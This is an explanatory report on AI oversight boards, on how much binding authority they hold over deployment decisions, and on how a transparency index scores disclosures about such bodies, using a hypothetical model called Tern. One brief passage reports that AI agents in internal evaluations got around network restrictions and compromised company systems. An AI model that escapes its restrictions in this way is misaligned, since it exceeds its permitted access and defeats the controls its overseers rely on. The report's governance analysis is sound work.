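# AI Oversight Boards and Their Binding Authority over Deployment Decisions

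## What an oversight body does that a risk evaluation does not

An AI oversight body is a standing group, inside or outside a company, that reviews the company's decisions about designing and deploying AI models. (A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT.) An oversight body may be called a safety committee, an ethics board or a trust, among other names, but its name does not reliably indicate its powers. One committee may be able to stop a release, while another with nearly the same name makes recommendations that the chief executive is free to ignore.

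A risk evaluation uses testing or analysis to estimate how dangerous a model is, but does not determine what anyone does about it. Large AI developers carry out many of these evaluations and tend to disclose them, though with limited detail about the methods, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025). Whether anyone has a model under control depends on who decides what to do about the results, though a long report full of test scores can give the impression that someone does. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) separates the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and observes that different parties currently hold them.

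In a hypothetical case, a company has built a model called Tern. Its testers have Tern help a person with no hacking training break into a copy of a hospital's computer network, and 7 of 20 attempts succeed. None succeeded with the company's previous model. The testers have learned something important about Tern, but the company's plans have not changed so far.

### Where the decisions fall in the life of a model

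Testing is one of several stages, and at each one someone has to decide whether to continue, change course or stop, even if they decide only by letting the schedule proceed.

| Stage | What someone has to decide | In Tern's case |
|---|---|---|
| Training plan | What the model should learn, from what data, with what safeguards | Whether to put thousands of hacking exercises into the training data |
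| Training | Whether to continue, adjust or halt the run | Whether to carry on once a half-trained Tern solves the easier exercises |
| Testing | Which dangers to test for, and whether the results call for more safeguards | Whether 7 break-ins out of 20 call for more work before anyone uses Tern |
| Internal use | Which staff may use the model, and what it may touch | Whether Tern may run code unattended on the company's own servers |
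| Limited release | Which outsiders get it first, and on what terms | Whether to offer Tern only to firms that defend networks |
| General release | Whether anyone may use it, and whether they can download it | Whether the public gets Tern, and which requests it must refuse |
| Later updates | Whether to extend, restrict or withdraw it | Whether to connect Tern to new tools, or pull it after criminals misuse it |

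Choices about training are design decisions. Making Tern available to staff, selected customers or the public requires a deployment decision. In practice the stages overlap, and staff may well be using a model while testers are still working on it.

Researchers disagree somewhat about where oversight matters most. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier call the deployment decision a decisive moment because a company can still find a flaw and hold the model back. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and want a record of the earlier ones that made it inevitable, such as which tests the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor. Both views have some merit. A committee that first hears of Tern a week before general release can still say no, but by then the company has spent the money and promised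 the product to customers, and it is months too late for the cheap remedy of leaving the hacking exercises out of the training data.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers have become more open about external releases, but that far less is known about how they decide on internal deployment, a company's use of its own model. Internal use also carries risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review tied only to public release does not cover runs like these.

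California's legislature seems to have seen the gap. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on developers of the most powerful models, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which would exclude use by the developer's own employees. The law therefore also requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, explains that they must also address the risk that a model circumvents the company's own oversight mechanisms.

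A company sets this out in its safety framework, a published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The California law requires developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and comply with it. Tern's company might have written in its framework that a model needs extra safeguards before release if it lets an untrained person break into a defended network.

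A framework may also contain triggers for testing. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, a company names points along the model's life at which it will run lighter tests. It can define them by elapsed time, by computing power used in training or by the number of people with access. Reaching such a point obliges the company to test, but does not by itself oblige anyone to bring Tern before an oversight body. A company could complete every scheduled test without the body ever meeting.

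### Evaluation, advice, decision and audit

Four different activities can follow from the finding about Tern, and company documents are often vague about which of them a given committee performs.

Evaluation produces a finding about risk and refines it. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes a two-step process. Testers first measure whether the model has a dangerous ability. If that ability crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and measures whether they work. Suppose the company trains Tern to refuse hacking requests, and successful break-ins fall from 7 in 20 to 1 in 20. Outside testers may then repeat the experiment, attack the safeguards with their own methods, or bring expertise that the company lacks. They may also examine whether the company's reasoning from test results to a release is sound. Someone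 still has to decide whether 1 in 20 is good enough when the target is a hospital. The Forum describes outside assessments as a complement to corporate governance, not a replacement for it.

The European code separates analysing risks from deciding whether they are acceptable. A company identifies the risks, analyses each one, and then determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The analysis can produce a number, but judging that number acceptable requires a criterion, preferably one the company fixed before it saw the result, and a person with the authority to apply it.

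An advisory body uses the evaluation to make a recommendation. It might read the Tern results and urge the company to wait six weeks, then offer the model to network defenders first. Managers may lawfully ignore this advice, but members can publish their view or resign, and either may embarrass the company into changing its decision. A case that Schuett and colleagues describe shows the limits of advice. Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons, had an ethics board for AI and policing. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned. The resignations drew attention to the plan and effectively ended the board.

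A decision determines whether Tern is released, released on conditions, delayed or cancelled. A body has binding authority if the company's managers must follow its decision and cannot reverse it on their own. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a company can actually stop a system, which they distinguish from recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing concerns.

Such authority can be a right to approve or a right to veto, which seem similar but have different results if the committee never meets. Tern would stay off the market if it needed the committee's approval, but could be released if the committee had only a veto. An approval right is therefore the stronger safeguard against neglect, though it also gives managers a reason to hurry the committee or to argue that Tern is a minor update outside its remit.

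It also matters who can override the body, that is, set its decision aside. Schuett and colleagues mention a contract under which the company's board of directors could overrule an ethics board by an equally large majority. The ethics board would still bind the managers under such a contract. If the chief executive can overrule it alone, what it issues is advice, whatever the charter calls it. (The legal sources of a body's power, such as contracts and company law, are a subject of their own.)

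One company can spread these functions over several groups. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A separate Safety and Security Committee has the authority to halt the release. Knowing only that OpenAI has a safety committee therefore reveals very little about who assesses risks, who approves a release and who can stop it.

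An auditor checks afterwards whether people followed the rules. For Tern, an auditor would check that the company ran the tests its framework required, that the right people saw the results before they decided, and that the safeguards they approved were working on the day of release. A terrible decision can still pass an audit. If the framework permits release at 1 break-in in 20, the auditor won't object to that rate, even though the hospital may have a serious complaint about it.

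The largest recent American initiative consists mostly of auditing. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each board of directors to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the signatories announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the dated commitments listed in *White House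 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) makes a release wait for the auditor or the committee, so a company could meet all of them and release Tern in the meantime.

### Three forms of oversight body

Most oversight bodies are committees of managers, committees of the board of directors, or bodies outside the company. Comparing them requires a little knowledge of company law.

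A company's board of directors supervises its managers and can replace the chief executive. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes principles of corporate governance, says a board's tasks include guiding strategy, monitoring managers' performance and overseeing risk management. Many directors work part-time and know mainly what the managers tell them.

A public benefit corporation is a company that seeks profit but must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its business affects. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm. This status affects what directors must consider when they discuss a model like Tern, but it does not create a group to review models or guarantee that the directors will discuss Tern at all.

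Managers can form an internal committee. For Tern, it might consist of the heads of research, security and product, who know the model well and can meet the same afternoon. Schuett and colleagues see better access to information as the chief merit of internal bodies. But senior management can dissolve such a body at will, and a member who objects to Tern may be opposing the person who sets their salary. The chief executive can let the committee decide, and its decisions may ordinarily be final, but the chief executive can usually take that authority back.

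A committee of the board of directors outranks the chief executive, so it can give orders that managers have to obey. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve developers, only three of which had any oversight by a risk committee at board level. In most cases, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. The framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, was among the clearest, since it left final decisions to the board or its risk management committee. The September accord should make such committees more common, although one set up to read audit reports may have no say over releases. Even a committee with that power would probably learn about Tern from a summary by the managers who want to release it.

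Bodies outside the company are the hardest for managers to pressure. Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known example, and in 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the board's members. The board's decisions concern content on Facebook and Instagram, so it is a precedent for the legal structure but not for reviewing a model like Tern. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept such a strong commitment. An external body without a firm legal basis still has little protection. Google closed an external advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, amid protest over some of the members.

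Some outside bodies have power over a company's directors but not directly over its models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as Stokel-Walker explains, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. If Tern were Anthropic's, trustees who opposed its release would have to replace directors, who would then have to instruct the managers. That might work over a year but would probably be too slow if the trustees had only a weekend. An outside testing firm has even less power, because its job ends when it delivers a report on Tern.

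### The questions a judge must answer

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. Someone judging an existing body from its documents asks much the same questions, but their order matters more, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

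The judge first decides what a company must have in place to get credit for oversight. Laws and transparency indexes have different requirements. The California law requires a company to describe how it reviews risk assessments before deployment. A framework in which the chief executive alone reads the Tern results and decides would apparently meet that requirement, but it would fail any standard that requires a second person with the power to refuse deployment.

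The next question is what the body reviews. If its charter mentions only "major public releases", the company can run Tern on its own servers for months and give it to selected customers before the body hears of it. Unless the body gets to see Tern, it doesn't matter whether the body's decision is binding, who could override it, or whether silence counts as consent.

The judge then looks at who sits on the body, who appointed them and who can remove them, since a binding vote means little if the chief executive picks the voters. Finally, the judge looks at whether the members can do the work. Five independent people with a full veto over Tern will most likely approve it if they have two days' notice, a 300-page evaluation to read and no security engineer to consult.

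## What transparency indexes count as oversight

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly scorecard of how much large AI developers disclose about themselves and their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that many products can build on. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the index, and one of its hundred questions concerns oversight bodies. A company can earn the point for that question with a committee that only gives advice, or by stating that it has no committee.

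### How the index works

Wan and colleagues write the hundred questions, which they call indicators, and choose companies to assess. They then gather information about each company, score every indicator as 0 or 1, and give the companies a chance to clarify their practices. For the 2025 edition, they contacted 23 companies and scored 13, each on one flagship model. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the reports behind the scores (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Seven companies submitted their own reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The index team prepared the reports on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, using an AI agent to look for material the team had missed.

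The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. Oversight accounts for only one of the 100 points. IBM earned that point for describing its ethics board, and earned another for naming its web crawler. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about a company's oversight from its total score.

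Wan and colleagues argue that most measurement in AI concentrates on what models can do and how dangerous they are, although companies make the core decisions that shape the technology. Readers will presumably want to know who makes those decisions. The index first changed its indicators in 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists a stronger focus on organisational practices among the changes. The current indicators cover oversight, as well as how a company organises its staff, whether it protects whistleblowers and what it has promised governments.

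The 2025 edition came out on 9 December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. The journal version of the paper by Wan and colleagues, published in 2026, is the same edition. The edition's scores therefore cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since overtaken.

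### A demanding definition and an easy point

Each indicator has a name, a question, notes for the scorers and an example of a satisfactory answer. The question for indicator 98, "Oversight mechanism", is whether the developer has an internal or external body that reviews core issues about the model before deployment. These issues may include the model's objectives, data use or risk mitigation.

The notes define an oversight mechanism as something "beyond mere external risk evaluation". The criterion is "whether a formal body regularly reviews design and deployment decisions". On its own, this would be a fairly demanding standard. It would exclude a manager who informally asks a few colleagues what they think of Tern, a panel that meets only once, after a scandal, and a group that reads test scores without looking at what the company plans to do about them. It makes sense that external evaluation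 alone doesn't count, because the index has separate indicators for outside parties that test a model.

But the notes set a much lower bar for earning the point. A company must disclose either that it has "such" a body, with "some description of its scope", or that it has no such body. It does not have to explain who the members are, how often they meet or what happens if they object to a release. The scorers do not seem to have read "such" strictly, as requiring a body that meets the full definition, since several answers they accepted fall well short of it.

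Four versions of Tern's developer would score as follows under the written rule.

| What the developer has | What it discloses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A committee that must approve every release | The committee, its scope and its power | 1 |
| An ethics board that gives advice | The board and the topics it reviews | 1 |
| No body; the chief executive decides | That it has no such body | 1 |
| A committee that must approve every release | Nothing | 0 |

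The index's example of a satisfactory answer describes an imaginary company with an advisory board of ethicists, academics and civil society representatives. The board meets monthly to review training processes and identify new risks, but its recommendations on deployment "are not binding". The company is admirably frank about what kind of people sit on the board, how often they meet, what they review and how little power they have over releases. Few of the real companies disclosed as much.

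### What the scorers accepted

For eight of the thirteen companies, the answers, scores and stated reasons were as follows.

| Company and model | Who prepared the report | What the answer contains | Score | Scorers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | IBM | An AI Ethics Board gives feedback before release | 1 | The board is an oversight mechanism |
| OpenAI, o3 | OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group compared test results with risk thresholds | 1 | The group suffices |
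| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Google | A Responsibility and Safety Council reviews assessments and may approve response plans | 1 | The council constitutes an oversight mechanism |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Index team | The Long-Term Benefit Trust and a Responsible Scaling Officer | 1 | The trust and the officer suffice |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Amazon | A company-wide governance programme, with no body named | 1 | Amazon describes its mechanism in its safety framework |
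| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Writer | An internal compliance committee meets quarterly | 1 | Internal body disclosed |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Meta | Nothing | 0 | Meta does not disclose this |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Index team | Nothing | 0 | No information on oversight in xAI's draft risk framework |

Amazon's answer is the least detailed of those that earned the point. In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, the company's entire response is that it has committed to incorporating its safety framework into an Amazon-wide "Responsible AI Governance Program". The answer does not identify who is responsible for Nova Premier, and the programme could include a powerful committee or just be a set of forms that engineers fill in. The scorers cited the framework itself, so they may have found a body there that Amazon left out of its answer.

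Writer, which sells AI to businesses, was more specific. According to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, staff from its research, security, privacy and legal teams attend the committee's quarterly meetings and review risks from the company's platform, including how it develops models. If the committee met in early March and Tern was ready in late March, the company could release it before the June meeting unless some other rule made it wait, and Writer mentions no such rule.

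In its answer for Anthropic, the index team quoted the company's statement that it does not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and added a description of the Responsible Scaling Officer. Stanford CRFM accepted both as oversight mechanisms. The officer is a staff member who reviews assessments of models and their safeguards and reports to the trust and the board of directors every quarter. Calling one person a formal body is a stretch, though one official can have real power over a release. The answer also leaves unclear whether releasing a new model counts as a day-to-day decision.

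### IBM's ethics board

IBM gives a longer and better answer in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, describing a board of leaders from across the company, including experts in AI research, law, policy, privacy and business operations. The board reviews the Granite models, including their proposed features and capabilities, and gives the technical teams "feedback and development considerations" before release. Its three stated missions are to provide guidance and decision-making support, keep the company's technology consistent with its values, and advance trustworthy AI for clients and society.

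This looks like a review of design decisions. In Tern's case, such a board might have questioned the hacking exercises while training was still being planned. IBM also makes clear that the members come from inside the company, so the board is not independent.

IBM's answer gives little sign that the board has the power to decide. IBM uses the words "guidance," "support," "feedback" and "considerations," which all fit an advisory body. Its teams can incorporate the board's feedback, but IBM mentions no duty to do so or to explain why they ignored it. "Decision-making support" suggests that somebody else makes the decision. IBM's internal rules may give the board stronger powers, and a board of senior leaders probably has influence without them. But the answer shows only that managers hear the board's opinion before a release.

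How much this matters depends on the model. Elsewhere in the same report, IBM describes Granite as a family of small language models for lower-risk uses. Advice from colleagues may be adequate for a model that summarises invoices, but it would be a weak safeguard for one that helps untrained people break into hospitals. Both models would earn the same point on the index.

### OpenAI's comparison with thresholds

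OpenAI's answer describes a single review, in which its Safety Advisory Group read the results of tests on o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. The group determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. OpenAI supported its answer with a sentence from its system card, the document it publishes about a model's testing and safeguards. Stanford CRFM awarded the point on the grounds that the group "suffices" as an oversight mechanism.

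The group's determination goes beyond raw test results, because someone had to judge whether the results met a threshold. That judgement can matter a great deal if a company's rules attach consequences to it. For example, if Tern's developer had to add safeguards to any model rated High, whoever assigned the rating would have considerable influence over the release, even without voting on it.

However, OpenAI's answer omits the training plan, what would have happened if o3 had reached the threshold, who decided to release the model once it had not, and whether the group could have asked for a delay on other grounds. It describes only the last step of a risk evaluation, in which people interpret the numbers. The definition in indicator 98 was supposed to require more than that. Perhaps the answer was accepted because the notes rule out only "external" risk evaluation, and this group is internal.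 That reading would be a little perverse, since employees who read their own company's test results are no closer to reviewing a decision than outsiders who read them.

One review of two models also does not amount to regular review. OpenAI's fuller documents may well settle some of these points, but the company did not have to include them in its answer, and the scorers did not mark it down for the gaps.

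Google came closest to describing a power to decide. When one of its models reaches an alert threshold for certain kinds of misuse, its Responsibility and Safety Council or a similar internal body reviews and approves a response plan, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. Approval implies much more authority than feedback, but approving a response plan is different from approving a model's release, and Google doesn't specify which body would approve the plan. None of the six successful answers in the table makes clear whether managers could release a model over the body's objection.

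### The case for scoring disclosure alone

A transparency index measures disclosure, so many of its indicators give a company a point for disclosing what it does, even if it does nothing. Amazon earned a point by disclosing that it does not coordinate evaluations with any government body. The AI company Writer earned one by acknowledging that it provides no documentation for responsible use and offers its model "as is". Admitting to withholding information does not earn a point, so Amazon scored 0 when it acknowledged that it does not disclose its system prompt, the default instructions that a model receives.

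There are good arguments for scoring disclosure rather than the quality of governance. If scorers rewarded only companies that have an oversight body, a company without one would have a reason to keep quiet about it, or to set up a committee that meets twice a year and never blocks anything. Experts also disagree about which kind of body works best, and scorers can assess disclosure without taking sides. They can also check disclosure by reading, whereas no one can tell from a web page whether a committee's veto would hold if the chief executive opposed it. Wan and colleagues also hope that their collection of reports will help others develop industry norms and disclosure laws.

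These arguments are persuasive, but they support rewarding full disclosure, and indicator 98 rewards very partial disclosure. If the purpose is to inform outsiders, the most useful fact a company could disclose is probably whether the body can stop a release. The imaginary company in the model answer discloses this, but most of the real companies left it out and lost no points.

The index is stricter about whistleblowers. Under indicator 99, a company with a whistleblower protection policy is supposed to disclose that the policy exists, what protections it offers, how the company handles reports, and whether anyone outside the company oversees the process. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI a 0 because its draft framework promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation but did not cover the last two items. Writer also scored 0 because it had an outside reporting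 channel but kept the details in its staff handbook. If the scorers had applied the same standard to oversight, Amazon's answer would surely have failed, and OpenAI's probably would have too.

Strict wording is not enough, though. Google earned the whistleblower point by quoting its code of conduct's ban on retaliation and naming the office to contact, although it did not mention outside oversight of the process. A better question about oversight bodies would help only if the scorers required a complete answer.

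### What a point does and does not reveal

A score of 1 on indicator 98 means the scorers were satisfied that a company had disclosed something about an oversight body, or had disclosed that it lacks one. A reader can use the score as a lead, since the company's answer usually names a committee or an official and sometimes links to a more detailed document. The score alone does not establish that an oversight body exists, that it can block a model, that it is independent of management, or that it reviews every release.

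A score of 0 is just as easy to misread. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta left the question about oversight blank. But under indicator 100, on commitments to governments, the company pointed to its Frontier AI Framework, which it described as covering how it considers risk in decisions to release models. The 0 records that Meta didn't answer the oversight question, and is not evidence that nobody at Meta reviews models.

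Scores also go out of date. For xAI, the index team relied on a draft framework from February 2025. xAI (2025) published a newer version dated 30 December 2025, three weeks after the index came out, and states that it complies with the California law on frontier developers. The newer document is the better starting point for judging xAI today. Wan and colleagues also found that companies which prepare their own reports and engage more with the team score considerably higher, so part of the gap between two companies' scores may reflect how much time they spent on the questionnaire.

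### The OECD's Hiroshima reports

The OECD runs another disclosure scheme, tied to a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in their Hiroshima process. Companies answer open-ended questions, and the OECD publishes the answers. This format allows much more detail than a score of 0 or 1, but it also lets companies choose what to emphasise.

Amazon's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) opens with the question of how the organisation defines and classifies different types of AI risk, including "unreasonable risks". This is a sensible start, but the question is about risk evaluation. Tern's developer could answer it with ten pages on the difference between a moderate and a severe cyber risk without mentioning who would decide whether to release Tern. Indicator 98 has faults, but it at least directs a company's attention to a body.

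In its report, the Israeli developer AI21 describes accountability as taking responsibility, "as a company and a set of individuals", for how its models behave. It says it demonstrates this primarily through transparency and engagement with customers, regulators and independent third parties, and cites its work with Stanford's transparency index as an example.

This is somewhat circular, because the index gives points for describing oversight and AI21 cites its participation in the index as a sign of accountability. Openness is still useful, since a customer who reads about a weak safeguard can complain or buy elsewhere, and a regulator can investigate. But neither customers nor the Stanford researchers can block the release of an AI21 model. A regulator might be able to, but its power to do so would come from a law, not from the company's openness.

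### A stricter question

A better version of indicator 98 could keep the principle of scoring disclosure and simply ask for more of it. It might read:

- Which body had to review this model, and at which points between the training plan and general release?
- Could the company have gone ahead if the body had refused, or had never met? Who could have overruled it?
- Who appoints and removes its members, and how many of them work for the company?

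The first item covers scope, the second authority and the third membership. A company would earn the point only by answering all three. A company without an oversight body could still earn it by saying so and naming the person who decides on releases. The index could print a short label next to the score, such as "none", "advisory", "veto" or "approval required", so that readers would not assume that every company with the point has a powerful oversight body.

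Tern's developer might answer that a five-member release committee reviewed the model before training, before staff used it and before general release. The company could not have released Tern without three votes in favour, and only the full board of directors could have overruled the committee. The directors appoint members for fixed three-year terms, and two of the five are employees. A company that has such a committee could write these three sentences in a few minutes.

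Under this question, IBM would have to expand its existing answer, which covers part of the scope and describes the members but omits who appoints them and what happens if the teams disregard their feedback. OpenAI would have to add nearly everything except the group's name and the fact that it reviewed the test results. Even the imaginary company in the model answer would fall short, because it never explains who chooses the ethicists.

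Harder questions might discourage companies from participating. Only 30% of those the index team contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. But the team can prepare a report without a company's help, as it did for Anthropic and xAI. The longer question would also make it clearer what to look for in those companies' documents.

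## Finding out which decisions the body reviews

A judge needs a list of the decisions a company makes about its models in a year and a list of the decisions its oversight body sees. Companies seldom publish either, so the judge has to piece both together from documents written for other purposes.

### The documents to collect

| Document | What a judge can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
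| Charter, which sets out the body's tasks and powers | Which decisions the company must bring to the body | Whether anyone has ever brought one |
| Bylaws, the company's rules for governing itself | Whether the directors created the body, and who can rewrite its charter | How managers treat a particular model |
| Safety framework | Which thresholds and reviews the company has promised | Whether the reviews took place |
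| System card | What the tests of one model found, and sometimes who reviewed them | Anything about models without a card, which may include those that only staff use |
| Regulatory filing | Statements that the company may face a penalty for getting wrong | Whatever the law does not ask for or the regulator keeps confidential |
| Court testimony | How people applied the rules on a particular occasion | Whether the witness is right, and whether the practice has changed since |

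The charter comes first because it should state what triggers a review. Without a charter, the judge has to fall back on the safety framework, which records promises. In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders could check that charge by looking for the publications, but they have no way to notice that a committee failed to meet.

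Filings can help show which decisions the body reviews. Some regulatory frameworks require companies to explain in a report on the model why they are deploying it, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A judge who can obtain such a report should look for any mention of a committee.

News of a cancelled release is weak evidence of which decisions an oversight body reviews. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that, in the company's words, "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. Somebody evidently had the power to stop that model, but it may not have been a committee, and the same people may not review every other model.

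Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely contains enough detail for firm conclusions, and that outsiders often can't tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. They want independent auditors to see governance records and interview staff. The most useful records for determining scope would be the body's agendas for the past year, which an auditor could compare with everything the company launched. Someone without that access can make a rougher comparison by listing the launches from press releases and checking which system cards mention a review.

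### The scope test

The judge can put these questions to the documents:

- Which models does the charter cover, and does it leave out small or specialised ones?
- Does the body review design decisions, such as the choice of training data, or only releases?
- Must the company wait for a review before its own staff use a model?
- Do updates count, including new tools for a model that is already public?
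- Does loosening a safeguard count?
- Does publishing a model's weights count? (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy.)
- Do contracts with governments count?
- Who decides whether a case meets the trigger?
- Does the body hear of the case early enough to change the outcome?

Each answer should cite the passage that supports it. If no document settles the question, the answer should be "unknown", because a company may well review decisions it has never written about.

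The question about staff use may matter most. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep some of their most advanced systems to themselves for competitive reasons, possibly for as long as those systems are in service. A body that reviews only public releases would never see a system kept internal. In April 2025 they wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent" for highly advanced systems, and they proposed a dedicated board to oversee it, supported by an Internal Deployment Team. California has since legislated on the subject, but whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use is still an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

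One approval before staff start using a model may not be enough. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that an internal system may be able to call on other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs that alter later models. No single review captures the combined risk of these abilities. A good clause therefore applies again whenever the company gives a model wider permissions.

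The charter needs to list changes to safeguards separately from releases, because a company can change safeguards without releasing anything. If Tern's developer switches some customers back to the version that wasn't trained to refuse hacking requests, the danger returns even though there has been no new release.

The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights it can't recall the copies, and anyone who has a copy can try to train the refusals away. The body should therefore review publishing the weights as a separate decision, even if the public has used the same model through a website for a year. A government contract may also involve an old model on new terms. The customer might want fewer refusals, or want to run Tern on a closed network where the company can't see what it does.

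### Twelve decisions in one year

Suppose Tern's developer makes twelve relevant decisions in a year.

The company releases two flagship models, Tern and a successor. It makes four updates: a retrained Tern that writes better code, a connection to a web browser, permission to work unattended for two days instead of one hour, and a move to cheaper chips that doesn't change the model. It also makes three internal deployments: first staff try Tern, then Tern starts running unattended on the company's servers, and later an early version of the successor begins writing the company's training software. The company changes two safeguards, dropping Tern's refusals for customers in the security business and adding a second filter for chemistry questions. Finally, it supplies a copy of Tern to a defence ministry.

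Under the charter, the committee reviews "major model releases." This covers the two flagships. A broader reading might also include the retrained Tern, but the product team is unlikely to read it that way.

A modest redraft would replace the phrase with "any release of a model outside the company". This brings in the retrained Tern and the ministry's copy, for a total of four. A more thorough version might read:

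"The committee must review each of these steps before the company takes it: making a new or retrained model available to anyone, including staff; giving an existing model new tools, permissions or users; and removing or weakening a safeguard."

| Decisions | "Major model releases" | "Any release of a model outside the company" | Thorough version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 flagship releases | 2 | 2 | 2 |
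| 4 updates | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 internal deployments | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 safeguard changes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 government contract | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 12 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The thorough version leaves out the cheaper chips and the extra filter. That is probably right, because covering all twelve decisions would be worse if it meant the committee spent an afternoon reviewing the chips.

The count is crude because it weighs a browser connection the same as a flagship. It also depends on who drew up the list. None of the twelve is a design decision, so even the thorough version would have missed the plan to train Tern on hacking exercises. If the company also adopted a training plan for each flagship, the list would grow to 14, but the clause would still cover only 10 until somebody added "starting a training run" to the clause. The judge should therefore write the list of decisions before reading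 the charter, so that its wording doesn't influence what goes on the list.

### Who decides that a case qualifies

Vague words in a charter give discretion to whoever applies them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a framework under which "large-scale internal deployments" go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) This framework is better than many because it covers internal use and makes the company wait for approval. But "large-scale" is vague. If 400 engineers are using Tern, their manager could honestly say that the deployment is large-scale or that it isn't. The evaluators gave the company 10% on whether it has a committee that advises management on risk, because the framework mentioned nothing more specific than an appropriate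 function or body.

The word "safety" causes a similar problem. One committee might take it to cover only catastrophic misuse, while another might also include a chatbot that encourages a teenager to stop eating. OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general don't define "safety and security".

The person who applies a term such as "major" often runs the project in question. Without lying or breaking a rule, a product team can decide that its update is minor and send nothing to the committee. The committee then has no refusal to record, so its minutes will show no sign of a problem.

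Senior managers can also tell people that a case is exempt from review. In May 2026, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré (2026), *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman rebutted testimony that disparaged his leadership the following week (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The jury rejected the lawsuit, which Musk had brought over OpenAI's shift away from its original form (Tabios (2026), *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati. If her account is right, the model's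 review depended on a legal opinion that she heard second-hand.

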